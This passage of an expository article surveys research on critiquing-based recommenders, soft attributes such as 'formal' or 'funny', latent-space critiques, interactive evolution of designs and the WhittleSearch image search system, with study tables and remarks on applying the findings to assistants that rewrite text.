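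These simulated shoppers knew their target and never chose a critique that would exclude it. In the low-support condition, they also picked the usable critique with the lowest support, which removes the most items, while in the high-support condition they picked the one with the highest. Part of the gap between 3.8 and 5.68 rounds may therefore come from how the simulated shoppers chose rather than from which critiques the system offered. Real shoppers don't know what share of the catalogue a critique would remove, and they can misread a critique or change their minds. The simulation measures how fast the method can be with an ideal user, but not whether people would use compound critiques.

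Real shoppers do choose compound critiques, but less often than the simulation suggested. Simulated shoppers chose one in 33–40% of rounds under the low-support rule. In Reilly and colleagues' first live trial, 83 people each used two systems to look for a laptop. They chose mined compound critiques in about 19% of rounds, and around four in ten sessions with the system that offered these critiques included none.

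Chen and Pu summarise an earlier live trial in which sessions averaged 29 rounds with unit critiques and 6 when shoppers actively chose compound ones. The compound critiques may account for only part of this gap, because shoppers decided whether to click on them. Those who did may have been more decisive, or may have happened to see a critique that suited them.

### Mined or utility-based critiques?

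The same live trial compared mined critiques with utility-based ones on a catalogue of about 400 laptops. Shoppers needed about the same number of rounds with each, between 8 and 10 on average, but strongly preferred the utility-based system. They rated its critiques easier to understand, at 1.18 against 0.86 on a scale from −2 to 2.

The two systems also looked different. The mined critiques appeared as a single line of text, while the utility-based ones had a more detailed layout that separated improvements from sacrifices and let shoppers preview the next laptop. Reilly and colleagues therefore ran a second trial, with more than 80 people, in which both systems used the detailed layout. Each person used one system to find a laptop and the other to find a camera, in varying order. After choosing, they saw the whole catalogue and could switch to a product they liked better. The trial measured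 accuracy as the share of people who kept their original choice.

| | Mined critiques | Utility-based critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Laptops (403): rounds | 6.6–7.0 | 9.2–10.1 |
| Cameras (103): rounds | 8.5 | 4.1 |
| Laptops: kept their choice | 64.6% | 68.4% |
| Cameras: kept their choice | 57.9% | 82.5% |

For cameras, the utility-based critiques were faster and more accurate, and both differences were statistically significant. For laptops, the mined critiques were faster, but the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.70). Reilly and colleagues suggest that mining suits larger and more complex catalogues, but two catalogues of different products are too few to confirm this.

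When the layouts were the same, shoppers no longer found one kind of critique significantly easier than the other, and their preferences were roughly balanced. Much of the preference for utility-based critiques in the first trial was probably due to the layout, which a simulation would not have revealed. The same problem can arise in studies of generative models, where a critique button and a rating button can differ in wording and position as well as in the kind of feedback they collect.

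Depending on the system and product, between 18% and 42% of shoppers preferred a different product once they saw all the options. Critiques had led them to something they were willing to buy, but not to their favourite. A user who stops critiquing an email may likewise have settled for a draft that is good enough, so a learning algorithm should not treat the final draft as the user's ideal.

### Suggested critiques or the shopper's own?

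Suggested critiques limit shoppers to what the system proposes. In example critiquing, shoppers compose their own by choosing whether to keep each product attribute's value, improve it or accept a worse one. *Evaluating Critiquing-Based Recommender Agents* (Chen and Pu, 2006) found that shoppers made more accurate decisions with less mental effort this way than with a system that suggested mined critiques. Still, about a third of the 36 participants preferred the suggestions, which they found intuitive and which made them think about trade-offs.

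In *Hybrid Critiquing-based Recommender Systems* (2007), Chen and Pu tested two systems that each combined two kinds of critiquing. Eighteen people used a system with suggested critiques and unit critiques, and another 18 used one with suggested critiques and a panel for composing their own. Each person looked for a tablet PC or a camera.

| | Suggested only | Suggested and own |
|---|---|---|
| Kept their choice | 6 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
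| Rounds | 11.1 | 4.6 |
| Time | 5.0 min | 5.5 min |
| Perceived effort (1–5) | 2.67 | 2.06 |
| Confidence in choice (1–5) | 3.5 | 4.0 |

Shoppers with the panel used it in about three quarters of their rounds, and 42% of the critiques they composed covered several attributes. They tended to use the suggestions early and their own critiques towards the end, perhaps because they had learned from the suggestions what was available.

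Chen and Pu report the gain in accuracy as significant, but an exact test on 12 of 18 against 6 of 18 gives p = 0.09. The panel may also not explain the whole gain, because the system with the panel returned several products after each critique, while the other returned one. In Chen and Pu's *Interaction design guidelines on critiquing-based recommender systems* (2009), a choice of several products to critique improved accuracy by itself. Counting rounds alone would exaggerate the panel's efficiency, because shoppers with the panel needed fewer than half as many rounds but spent longer on each and took no less time overall.

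Better suggestions can reduce the need for the panel. Chen and Pu first tested their combined method by replaying the records of 54 real shoppers who had composed their own critiques. In each round, they checked how closely the best of four suggestions matched what the shopper had asked for. The combined method matched 67% of the request on average, and Zhang and Pu's utility-based critiques matched 64%. Critiques from mining alone or from fixed buttons matched about a quarter. The shopper's final choice appeared among the recommended products for 57% of shoppers with the combined method and 33% with mining alone.

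Replaying records is more realistic than inventing a target, because the tastes and critiques come from people. But the shoppers in the records never saw these suggestions, so the replay cannot show how the suggestions would have changed their minds. This is a serious limitation if people form their preferences while shopping.

Chen and Pu then ran a live study with 44 new shoppers. Half saw suggestions from the combined method, and the other half saw mined suggestions. All of them could also compose their own critiques.

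| | Combined method | Mining alone |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions used per person | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Own critiques per person | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| Time | 4.1 min | 6.0 min |
| Pages visited | 6.2 | 10.6 |
| Products displayed | 53.5 | 22.3 |

Shoppers accepted the better-matched suggestions more often and finished about a third sooner. Their confidence in their choice was about 3.8 out of 5 in both groups. The combined method's interface also showed sample products under each suggestion, so shoppers may have finished sooner partly because they saw more products at once.

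Across these studies, critiques helped people find acceptable products in a few rounds. Most of the comparisons are between critiquing systems, so they provide little evidence on whether critiques work better than ratings or pairwise choices. An exception listed in Chen's overview is a study of 28 people looking for a flat, in which trading off attributes through example critiquing improved the accuracy of their decisions by up to 57%. Many participants in Chen and Pu's studies were university students, and all of the purchases were hypothetical.

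### Critiques as vectors

A laptop catalogue lists price and weight, but a film catalogue has no column for "violent" or "funny", and people disagree about which films are funny. Latent critiquing doesn't need such columns because it works in a latent space, where each user and each item is a vector learned from past behaviour. The system predicts how much a user will like an item by taking the dot product of their vectors (multiplying matching entries and adding the results).

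The system also learns a vector for each descriptive word, for example from the reviews in which the word occurs. A critique then moves the user's vector:

- "more violent": u′ = u + λc
- "less violent": u′ = u − λc

Here u is the user's vector, c is the vector for "violent" and λ is the strength of the critique. Some versions take a weighted average of u and c instead, which stops the user's vector from growing with every critique.

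In a two-dimensional example, a user is at (0.8, 0.6) and "violent" is at (0.6, 0.8). The catalogue has a thriller at (0.6, 0.7), a heist comedy at (0.8, −0.1) and a slow drama at (−0.5, −0.6). The user has just watched the thriller and asks for something less violent.

| λ | User's vector | Thriller | Heist comedy | Slow drama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.8, 0.6) | **0.90** | 0.58 | −0.76 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.2) | **0.44** | 0.38 | −0.37 |
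| 1 | (0.2, −0.2) | −0.02 | **0.18** | 0.02 |
| 2 | (−0.4, −1.0) | −0.94 | −0.22 | **0.80** |

At a strength λ of 0.5, the thriller still comes first, and the user will feel ignored. At 1, the heist comedy comes first. At 2, the system recommends the slow drama, which was the user's least favourite before the critique. This is miscalibration, and the critique doesn't help in choosing λ. The vector for "violent" also has a large first entry, which in this catalogue separates the heist comedy from the slow drama. Moving away from violence therefore also moves the user away from whatever that entry represents, such as a fast pace.

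A filter cannot fail in this way, because after "cheaper" the next laptop always costs less, whatever else changes. A vector doesn't guarantee this, but it can handle attributes that no one has measured, and it ranks every item instead of excluding some. It can also combine contradictory critiques, since "more violent" and "less violent" at equal strength cancel out.

Negative critiques are often harder to apply than positive ones, even though the two are exact opposites in the formula. "Funnier" points towards a region with many known funny films. "Less violent" points away from violent films without specifying a destination, and reversing the "violent" vector may lead to films that are merely unlike thrillers in every respect. Reviews make this worse because reviewers mention violence more readily than its absence. A system that treats every negative critique as a rejection of the attribute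 will also overshoot for users who want only slightly less violence.

### Typed critiques and feed buttons

The systems in these studies mostly offered buttons and menus, whereas a language model can accept a critique in any wording. It can turn "too dark for me" into an attribute and a direction, which a shop can then pass to a filter, a utility function or a latent space. In the restaurant study mentioned earlier, "It has a freaking band!" was a request for somewhere quieter. A model may interpret this correctly, but the system still can't act on it if the restaurant database has no information about noise.

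Large platforms ask for feedback with simpler controls, such as "not interested" or "show less like this" beside a video or post. These buttons give a direction without an attribute, so they are not full critiques. Someone who presses "show less" on a long political video by a particular creator may object to the length, the politics or the creator. The system has to infer which, much as the robot arm had to infer which change a push was meant to make. If it infers "politics" when the person disliked the creator, it will remove videos they wanted and keep showing that creator's videos on other topics.

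The results from shopping don't carry over easily to these buttons. A laptop shopper sees the effect of "cheaper" in the next item and can correct it immediately. A feed combines each press with many other signals, such as what the person watches and for how long, so a press may have little visible effect even if the system records it. People who see no effect have little reason to press again. Feeds also have no final purchase to measure accuracy against, and someone may keep watching the kind of video they asked to see less of.

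A platform could make the feedback more precise by using suggested critiques. After someone presses "show less", it could offer "shorter", "less political" and "other creators", and apply the one they choose.

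## What does "more formal" mean when people disagree about it?

A system can act on a critique only if it can identify the direction the word refers to. A shop can look up which laptops are "cheaper", but emails have no recorded formality value, and people disagree about what makes one more formal. A tenant writing to request a repair may think of "Dear Mr Harris" and complete sentences, while a friend who works in law may think of numbered paragraphs and a deadline.

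*On Interpretation and Measurement of Soft Attributes for Recommendation* (Balog, Radlinski and Karatzoglou, 2021) defines a soft attribute as a property that one item can be said to have more of than another, but that is not a verifiable fact on which everyone can agree. A film's violence is a soft attribute. A laptop's price is not, because it can be verified, even though one laptop can have a higher price than another. The name of a film's director meets neither condition.

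### How far do people agree?

To find attributes that people use, Balog and colleagues searched more than 500 conversations about films for remarks containing "more", "less" or "too". They found 173 soft attributes and studied 60 of them. Fewer than half of the 60 appear in the Tag Genome, a widely used set of film tags.

About 100 raters marked which of 300 popular films they had seen. For each attribute, such as violence, a rater then saw one of these films as an anchor and sorted about ten others as less violent than the anchor, about as violent, or more violent. This produced about 250,000 pairwise judgements, a fifth of them ties.

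| Attribute | Agreement score | Estimated share of contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Scary | 0.962 | 8% |
| Violent | 0.946 | 11% |
| Romantic | 0.885 | 23% |
| Original | 0.808 | 38% |
| Boring | 0.791 | 42% |
| Overrated | 0.766 | 47% |

The scores make agreement look higher than it was. They count ties as agreement, and the formula also compares each judgement with itself, so two raters who contradict each other score 0.5 instead of 0. Most pairs of films had only two raters, so doubling a score's distance from 1 roughly estimates how often raters contradicted each other. By this estimate, raters contradicted each other on "overrated" about half the time, as they would have by tossing coins.

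The most contested words, such as "overrated" and "entertaining", are nearly verdicts on the film. A request for something "less boring" is phrased as a critique but gives the system little more information than a thumbs down would. Opposites can also differ in usefulness. "Intense" scored 0.937, so "more intense" is a safer request than "less boring".

Even the agreement on "violent" may not hold for films with similar levels of violence. Balog and colleagues picked films from across the estimated range of each attribute, and it is easier to order a war film and a family comedy by violence than two thrillers.

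Raters put about a third of the films in the "about the same" box. Balog and colleagues suggest using these films to work out how large a change must be to satisfy a critique.

### How does a word become a direction?

The earlier film example didn't explain where the vector for "violent" came from. In *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems*, Göpfert, Haig and colleagues (2022) find such vectors using concept activation vectors, a technique from research on interpreting neural networks. A concept activation vector is a direction in a model's internal space that corresponds to a human concept, such as stripes in an image classifier. Steering vectors apply a similar idea to language models. For films, the method has four steps.

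1. The system learns its user and film vectors from star ratings alone, without any descriptive words.
2. It collects examples of the word. If a user has tagged some films "violent" and given others only different tags, the first group serves as positive examples and the second as negative ones.
3. It searches for a vector c that gives each user's "violent" films higher scores than the same user's other tagged films. A film's score is the dot product of c and the film's vector x.
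4. It tests c on tags that it did not use in step 3.

In step 3, the penalty for a "violent" film i and another film j is

log(1 + e^−(c·xᵢ − c·xⱼ)).

This is the penalty used to train a Bradley-Terry reward model, with "more violent" in place of "better". In the earlier example, the thriller scores 0.92 on the "violent" vector and the heist comedy 0.40. If a user tagged only the thriller as violent, the penalty is 0.47, compared with 0.69 if the two films had equal scores.

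People often have different thresholds for applying a tag, and comparing films within one user's tags avoids this problem. One person may call both films violent and another may call neither violent, even though they agree that the thriller is more violent.

Göpfert and colleagues tried this on 164 tags from the film site MovieLens. The directions put about 80% of held-out pairs in the right order, with 91% for "sci-fi" and 78% for "funny". As a control, they invented a tag for films released in odd-numbered years. The method did no better than chance on it, as it should, because nobody chooses films that way. But a space learned from ratings contains the attributes that influence ratings, so it may also have no direction for something that only a few users care about.

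A straight direction also cannot represent someone who likes films to be somewhat violent, which is the same limit as in the weights version of the email example. Göpfert and colleagues therefore also looked for directions in the hidden layers of a neural network, where a straight line can correspond to a curve in the final space. Accuracy rose slightly, to 82%.

### What if a word has several meanings?

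Radlinski, Boutilier and colleagues (2022), in *Subjective Attributes in Conversational Recommendation Systems*, distinguish three ways in which people disagree about a word:

- They may draw the line in different places. Two shoppers with different budgets can disagree about whether a camera is inexpensive.
- They may put items in a different order. One person finds political satire funnier than slapstick, and another finds the reverse.
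- They may use the word as shorthand for different features. A "safe" car may need good child restraints for a young parent and high-performance brakes for a sports-car enthusiast.

Two shoppers who disagree about what counts as cheap still mean the same thing by "cheaper", so different thresholds do little harm to a critique. But when people disagree about which films are funnier than others, "funnier" should lead them to different films, and no single direction will suit everyone.

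People can disagree about what an attribute means even when they are all given the same definition. Kovashka and Grauman (2015), in *Discovering Attribute Shades of Meaning with the Crowd*, showed people a dictionary definition of an attribute and asked whether it applied to each of 50 pictures. For shoes, the attributes included "formal" and "open". Some people may call a shoe open because it shows the toes, and others because it has no back. Asking which of two shoes is "more open" would not help, because the answer depends on which meaning a person uses.

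Göpfert and colleagues find the different meanings by sorting users into groups. For a given number of groups, the system fits a direction to each group's tags, then moves each user to the group whose direction best orders the films that user tagged. It repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. To choose the number of meanings, it starts with one and adds one at a time until the improvement becomes negligible.

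They tested this by merging the tags "parody", "satire" and "dark humor" into a single tag, "funny", with each user keeping only one of the three meanings. Using several directions instead of one raised the share of pairs ordered correctly from 71% to 87%. It also raised accuracy on the odd-year tag from 51% to 59%, even though that tag has only one meaning, so some of the gain on "funny" may come from the extra freedom to fit the data.

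The harder test compares the directions with the judgements that Balog and colleagues collected. Göpfert and colleagues report rank correlations, which can be converted into the share of pairs ordered correctly. This share excludes ties and gives double weight to pairs in which the rater placed one film above the anchor and the other below it.

| Source of the directions | One meaning per word | Several meanings |
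|---|---|---|
| MovieLens tags (36 attributes) | 60% | 69% |
| Raters' comparisons (60 attributes) | 76% | 83% |

The system learned much more from comparisons than from tags. A tag records only that a film is violent, while a critique requires the system to rank two violent films by how violent they are. Balog and colleagues found that tags can also make a poor test. A simple text search of film reviews put about 90% of pairs in the right order when it only had to separate tagged films from untagged ones, but 56% when tested against the raters' judgements.

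The gain from using several meanings is less certain. For the directions learned from tags, Göpfert and colleagues assigned each rater to the meaning that best fitted their judgements, then measured accuracy on the same judgements. They do not explain how they assigned new raters in the other test. Each rater sorted only about one set of films per attribute, which left little other data for assigning them. The 83% may therefore overestimate how well the system would interpret a new user's next critique.

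Once the system has a direction for what a user means by a word, a critique using that word moves the user's vector in that direction. In simulations, the system showed ten films at a time, and the simulated user named the attribute whose change would improve the list most. The recommendations improved over successive critiques and then levelled off. But in the simulation based on MovieLens ratings, the users' meanings were the system's own directions, so the system could not misunderstand them. Göpfert and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and call for studies with real critiques.

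### Turning complaints into preferences

A language model may be able to infer the attribute when a complaint doesn't name one. *It doesn't look good for a date* tested this by giving GPT-3, a 2020 model, ten examples of complaints paired with preferences, followed by a new complaint. For "That's not good for a date", the model produced "a more romantic place". It could also interpret complaints with no obviously negative words, turning "How come they only serve that much?" into a preference for larger portions.

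The model's first answer was accurate for 87.6% of the study's 340 complaints. Most of the failures involved vague complaints. For example, the model turned "Jalapeños are my limit" into a preference for food without jalapeños, although the speaker can apparently tolerate them.

The researchers then used either the complaint or the preference to search for similar sentences in positive reviews of 15 restaurants. A human judge decided whether each result met the user's need.

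| Search text | First result suitable | Top three results suitable, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Original complaint | 25.6% | 25.0% |
| Inferred preference | 57.4% | 52.5% |

The search matches sentences with similar meanings, so a complaint often retrieves what the user wants to avoid. "I don't really like seafood" retrieved sentences about shrimps, tuna and scallops. After the model turned it into "I prefer beef or chicken", the first result praised the beef brisket. Among the 170 single complaints for which the inferred preference worked better, 46% required common sense, 24% named the opposite of what the user wanted, and 22% ruled out one option in a group, as the seafood complaint did.

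The comparison somewhat favours the inferred preferences, because the researchers kept the best of three attempts when the model's first answer was poor. They believe this made little difference, and it happened in only 42 cases, which could hardly explain a doubling in precision. A more important limitation is that the people who complained never confirmed the model's guesses. "More romantic" is a sensible reading of the complaint about a date, but it may mean candles to one diner and a quiet corner to another. The model replaces an unclear complaint with a soft attribute, and the system still has to determine what that attribute means to the user.

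### What does a comparison avoid?

A pairwise comparison doesn't require a shared vocabulary. When the tenant prefers version B, the assistant has to measure how the two emails differ, but it doesn't need to know what the tenant would call the difference, and the tenant may not have a word for it. With a critique, the assistant doesn't have to guess which difference mattered, but only if it and the tenant use the word in the same way.

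In the weights version of the email example, suppose the assistant's direction for "formal" is 30 degrees away from the tenant's. If all tastes are equally likely, the assistant will misjudge whether the tenant wants more or less of what it calls formality one time in six. The bare direction carries only 0.35 bits about that question instead of 1 bit. At 90 degrees it carries no information, and beyond that the assistant will usually move the wrong way.

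A word's effect on a language model's output can differ from what people expect. Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025), in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, estimated which words have similar effects on a model's output, looked for pairs that human annotators considered a bad match, and tested those pairs on actual text. When Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, edited text to be more "humorous", the result was more demeaning every time. When asked for "enthusiastic" writing, it produced something more dishonest 97% of the time. Jones and colleagues were searching for the worst mismatches, so these figures don't indicate how common such mismatches are, but they do show that a model can follow a critique in a way the user would reject.

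### Can a system learn what one person means?

A system can learn what its users mean by a word. This takes little data when users share a meaning. Balog and colleagues came close to their best results with judgements from about 20 raters per attribute, although contested attributes remained harder to predict. Separating several meanings takes more people. Göpfert and colleagues used about 100 raters, each of whom sorted around ten films per attribute, and found an average of about four meanings per word.

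One person rarely provides enough data to learn a direction for them alone. In Kovashka and Grauman's study, models trained on groups of people with similar interpretations predicted a person's labels better than a single shared model or models fitted to individual users. A practical system would therefore learn the common meanings from many people and then work out which one a new user has in mind. Choosing among four equally likely meanings takes two bits of information, which requires at least two error-free comparisons whose answers depend on the meaning. Göpfert and colleagues suggest questions such as "Which of these two books is more thought-provoking?", but have not tested them on users.

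These questions are themselves comparisons, so critiques don't eliminate the need for comparisons. But they are about what a word means rather than what the user likes, and the answers can help with every later critique that uses the word. A few such questions might be worthwhile for someone who often asks for "funnier" films, but probably not for someone who wants one email rewritten.

A natural alternative is to ask users to explain in words what they mean. Radlinski and colleagues expect this to work for a word like "safe", because a driver can list the features that matter. For a word like "funny", they expect that users will generally have to judge specific items.

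*Let Me Clarify* provides some evidence on verbal explanations. First, 62 people interpreted and rated descriptions of school essays, such as "the ideas should be well argued". Descriptions they rated as softer also drew more distinct interpretations (correlation 0.73). A description's softness fell by 1.94 points on a five-point scale in prepared dialogues that made it steadily more specific, but rose by 0.73 points in dialogues that introduced a new aspect halfway through.

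The results were less orderly in real conversations. The researchers built a system that asks clarifying questions and turns the answers into small programs that score essays. When 32 people tried it, the estimated softness of their descriptions rose almost as often as it fell. They did not report expressing their intentions significantly better than with an ordinary chat assistant. One participant, who wanted to capture honesty in writing, complained that the system "kept pulling me back to facts and structure". Many of the programs from both systems were also crude, with 63% relying on fixed word lists and 38% giving a score of zero to more than half of the essays in a sample.

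Another approach is to model uncertainty about what a word means. *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (2023) extends concept activation vectors so that this uncertainty affects how the system updates its beliefs about the user. The method accounts for sparse and noisy data but sets aside the possibility that different users mean different things by the same word.

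Even a correctly learned meaning can become wrong. Radlinski and colleagues note that a restaurant may seem posh to someone in their home town but not abroad, and that people use words differently as they learn more about a subject. The tenant may mean one thing by "formal" when writing to a landlord and another when writing to a court. While steering, the tenant can see when the assistant has used the wrong meaning and correct it in the next message. A developer who trains a model on stored critiques doesn't get these corrections, and may teach the model to apply the most common meaning of "formal" to everyone.

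## How does naming a change compare with picking favourites in image search and design?

People who know what they want usually need to give fewer answers to find it when they name a change than when they mark which examples are close. Picking favourites suits people who have no target in mind or no words for it, and it can lead them to things they would not have asked for. The evidence for naming a change is stronger, partly because researchers tend to test both methods by giving people a target to reproduce.

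### Breeding designs by picking

In interactive evolution, a person breeds designs by picking the ones they like. The program shows a set of variants, such as 20 pictures, and the person picks from them. The program then mutates the picks (changes them slightly at random) and recombines them, so that a new picture gets some features from each of two parents. The person picks again from the new generation, and the cycle repeats. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm decides which variants survive using a formula for quality, called a fitness function. Interactive evolution uses the person's judgement instead, so it works even when nobody can write the formula.

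*Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2002) traces the method to a 1986 program by the biologist Richard Dawkins, which grew insect-like figures from branching lines. The survey covers about 250 papers, on subjects from jazz melodies to car design. Hearing aids are a good example of why people use the method. Researchers let wearers rate the sound while a program adjusted the settings, because nobody else can hear what the wearer hears.

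Police sketches show a weakness of naming features. To build a face from parts, a witness has to say that the nose was large or the eyes were narrow, and Takagi notes that ordinary witnesses find such details hard to remember. With interactive evolution, witnesses can react to whole faces instead.

Takagi assumes that people judge each design by its distance from a goal they have in mind, as in the target version of the email example. Their judgements drift over a session, but this does little harm, because the search only has to reach a region where the person can no longer tell the designs apart. In some programs people score each design, while in the simplest they only answer yes or no. Choosing one picture out of 20 gives up to 4.3 bits of information, slightly more than a critique with eight attributes to choose from, but it doesn't show which feature the person liked.

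### User fatigue

Evolutionary algorithms work best with large populations and many generations, but people tire long before that. Takagi puts the limit at 10 or 20 generations. The size of each generation is also limited. Pictures fit side by side on a screen, but people have to hear melodies one after another and remember them. Text is probably closer to music. Twenty versions of the tenant's email to the landlord would mean reading more than 1,100 words per generation.

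One remedy is to share the work among users. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes a website where users can start from random shapes or branch from a picture someone else published. A user who branches inherits all the generations behind that picture. The pictures can also become more complex, because the algorithm starts with small genomes and gradually adds genes. Earlier shared systems often combined everyone's votes into a single line of evolution, and conflicting tastes led to mediocre compromises. Picbreeder avoids this by letting each branch follow one person's taste. By 2011, its users had published over 7,000 pictures from more than 140,000 generations, although most visitors to the site showed little interest in breeding anything.

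Another way to reduce user fatigue is to train programs to predict the user's scores. Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues (2006) did this in *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation* for designs of a tiny mechanical resonator, so that the person had to score fewer of them. The reward model in RLHF serves much the same purpose.

When a neural network replaces human raters, its scores can rise without the images becoming more appealing to people. In *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space* (Hall and Yaman, 2024), five people guided the evolution of abstract art for 25 generations by rating 15 images in each. In a parallel run from the same starting images, a neural network trained on ratings of photographs replaced the five people. Scores rose in both runs. Thirty-one new judges then compared the best images from each run with random images from the same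 generator. They preferred the images evolved with human ratings 60% of the time and those evolved with the network's ratings 49% of the time, which is no better than chance. The network was not trained on the five people's ratings, so one trained on the user's own picks might do better.

Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis (2023), in *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity*, point out that users also lose immediate control when a model picks on their behalf for several generations, and that the model may follow their latest picks too closely or not closely enough. Their own method keeps the user in control but shows only four designs per round, drawn from a small region around the last pick using several sampling rules that keep them different from one another. They tested it on floor plans with artificial users, who don't get tired, so its effect on fatigue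 remains unknown.

Pallez, Collard and colleagues (2007), in *Eye-Tracking Evolutionary Algorithm to minimize user fatigue in IEC*, proposed replacing clicks with gaze, assuming that people look longer and more often at what they like. People may also stare at a picture because it is odd. The researchers had no eye tracker, so they asked people to move a mouse to wherever they were looking, and they report no measurements of fatigue.

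### Breeding images from a trained generator

A trained image generator can reduce the rounds of picking needed, because nearly every variant it produces is already plausible. *Deep Interactive Evolution* (Bontrager, Lin and colleagues, 2018) trained separate generative adversarial networks (GANs) for shoes, faces and chairs. In a GAN, an image generator learns to fool a second network that tells real images from generated ones. Each generator turns a list of 20 numbers, a point in its latent space, into a picture.

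The user sees 20 pictures generated from random points, picks any number of them and sets the strength of mutation with a slider. If the user picks three, the next generation contains those three, 15 children and two completely new pictures. Each child takes each of its 20 numbers at random from one of two picked parents. The program also adds random noise to about half of the picks and children, so a picture the user liked may come back changed.

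Sixteen volunteers practised on chairs, then tried to reproduce a shoe and a face, with at least ten generations for each. Afterwards they chose the best picture from a shuffled set of all those they had picked.

| | Shoes | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated success (1–5) | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Point in the session where the best picture appeared | 56% | 79% |

Many volunteers found their target shoe within a few generations, and the later pictures were nearly identical. The faces were still improving towards the end, so more generations might have helped. But the face task was also harder. The target shoe came from the generator itself, while the target face was a photograph that the generator may have been unable to reproduce. People also notice small differences between faces more readily than between shoes.

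More than half of the volunteers broke the target down into features, such as hairstyle and face shape. They picked the best example of each and hoped recombination would bring the features together. They could probably have named what they wanted, but the program recorded only which pictures they picked, so a face chosen for its hair also passed on its nose. A quarter went by overall likeness instead. Some volunteers enjoyed the unpredictability, while others found the lack of control frustrating. Volunteers most often asked for a way to keep the best picture and for a fresh batch of random ones.

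### "Like these, but more formal"

*WhittleSearch* (Kovashka, Parikh and Grauman, 2015) describes an image search system that lets people name the feature they want changed. A shopper looking at a page of shoes can ask for some "like these, but more formal". To do this, the system learns to measure formality in a picture before any search begins.

For each attribute, crowd workers look at pairs of images and say which has more of it. The system then fits a ranker, a formula that scores an image by a weighted sum of its colours and textures. It chooses the weights so that the image with more of the attribute gets the higher score in as many pairs as possible. The rankers put 23% of test pairs in the wrong order for shoes, 30% for faces and 33% for outdoor scenes. In a separate check, people disagreed on only about 6% of answers.

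During a search, each remark becomes a constraint, and the simplest version of the system scores an image by counting the constraints it meets. Suppose a shopper sees a loafer and a patent-leather pump, and asks for something more formal than the loafer but less formal and less shiny than the pump. A brogue that meets all three constraints scores 3. A canvas trainer scores 2 because it is less formal than the loafer. The system sorts the whole collection by score and shows the top images, and the shopper can then add more remarks.

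Incremental critiquing scores laptops in much the same way, but WhittleSearch doesn't need a catalogue that lists formality. The two remarks about formality also set a lower and an upper limit, so together they indicate roughly how formal the target is, which a single critique leaves open.

### Naming changes or marking images?

Kovashka and colleagues compared WhittleSearch with relevance feedback, in which people mark images as similar or dissimilar to what they want. The comparison is somewhat relevant to picking favourites, because the simplest form of interactive evolution also collects a yes or no for each image. But the search engine trains a classifier on the marked images and searches a fixed collection, whereas evolution makes new images.

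The experiments used 14,658 pictures of shoes, 772 photographs of faces and 2,688 outdoor scenes. Much of the testing relied on simulated users because human answers are expensive. Over repeated rounds of simulated feedback, naming a change found the target faster for shoes and scenes but had only a slight advantage for faces. The face collection showed just eight people, so marking one photograph of the right person as relevant brought up many others without any description of facial features.

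The benefit of naming a change also depended on which images the simulated user could react to. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the top 50 results matched a ranking by similarity to the target.

| Images to react to | Feedback | Shoes | Faces | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All close to the target | Named changes | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| | Relevant or irrelevant | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
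| Half close, half far | Named changes | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| | Relevant or irrelevant | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Relevance feedback needs both good and bad examples, and when it had both, it beat naming a change on face images. When every image is close to the target, marking each one as relevant or irrelevant does little to tell them apart, but naming a change still describes the remaining difference. Someone polishing a nearly finished email is in a similar position. The simulation may exaggerate the advantage of naming a change, though, because the simulated user marked the least similar quarter of the images as irrelevant even if they were fairly close to the target.

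The simulation also favoured naming a change because the simulated user's remarks came from the system's own attribute scores, with some noise in the ranking. "Shinier" therefore meant almost the same thing to the user and the system, which isn't the case with real people.

Kovashka and colleagues therefore also collected answers from crowd workers, for 16 targets in each collection. After eight pieces of feedback, naming a change mostly did better than picking favourites, but the two methods were about equal on scenes. People may have found attributes such as "perspective" harder to judge than the shininess of a shoe. These answers were still cleaner than a typical user's, because the workers could see the target, and the researchers took a majority vote among up to five workers and used the answers given with the most confidence.

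Reacting to examples worked better than only naming attributes at the start. A search that counted how many attributes an image shared with the target scored 40% lower on average than WhittleSearch with 40 remarks. In another test, crowd workers started from shoes that matched three keywords, and naming changes still worked better than marking images.

### Questions about the median image

An active version of WhittleSearch chooses the comparisons itself. It sorts the collection by each attribute and finds the median image. The user is then asked, for example, whether the target is more, less or equally pointy compared with that image. "More" or "less" makes half of the collection less likely, and the next question about pointiness uses the median of the other half. The system keeps one such question ready for each attribute and chooses the one expected to reduce uncertainty most.

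The system can't simply throw away half of the images after each answer. If the shoe rankers' errors were independent, and as common here as in the test pairs, ten comparisons in a row would all come out right only 7% of the time. In simulations, a version that discarded images in this way lost the target in about 93% of searches. The actual system keeps every image and multiplies probabilities:

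P(relevant) = P(fits answer 1) × P(fits answer 2) × …

An image that contradicts one answer drops down the list, but it can recover if it fits the others.

With simulated users, this version needed 12 questions on average to bring the target shoe into the top 40 of the full collection. If every answer had been correct and had halved the remaining shoes, it would have taken nine. Asking about the current best match, with an attribute chosen at random, took 21. A chat assistant that always shows its best draft and waits for a critique is closer to the slower method. It might learn faster by showing a draft chosen to resolve an uncertainty about what the user wants, but the user would then have to read a draft that isn't the assistant's best guess.

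The active version also overtook relevance feedback in the simulations, after trailing for the first few rounds because relevance feedback started with two marked images and the attribute methods started with only one remark. Users took a similar time to answer each kind of question, at 6.4 seconds for a comparison on a named attribute and 5.5 seconds for a yes or no. In live searches among 1,000 shoes, the active version took an average of 1.9 rounds to show something very similar to the target, compared with 3.15 rounds for questions about the best match.

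Letting people choose their own remarks took longer but gave slightly better results. In a comparison on 20 shoe searches, users were more confident about remarks they had chosen themselves, often because those remarks were obvious. An obvious remark can be nearly useless. For example, saying that the target is shorter on the leg than a boot hardly narrows the search, because most shoes are. But some users noticed a distinctive feature that the system had not yet asked about. Shoppers in Chen and Pu's studies could also compose their own critiques.

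### Sliders without names

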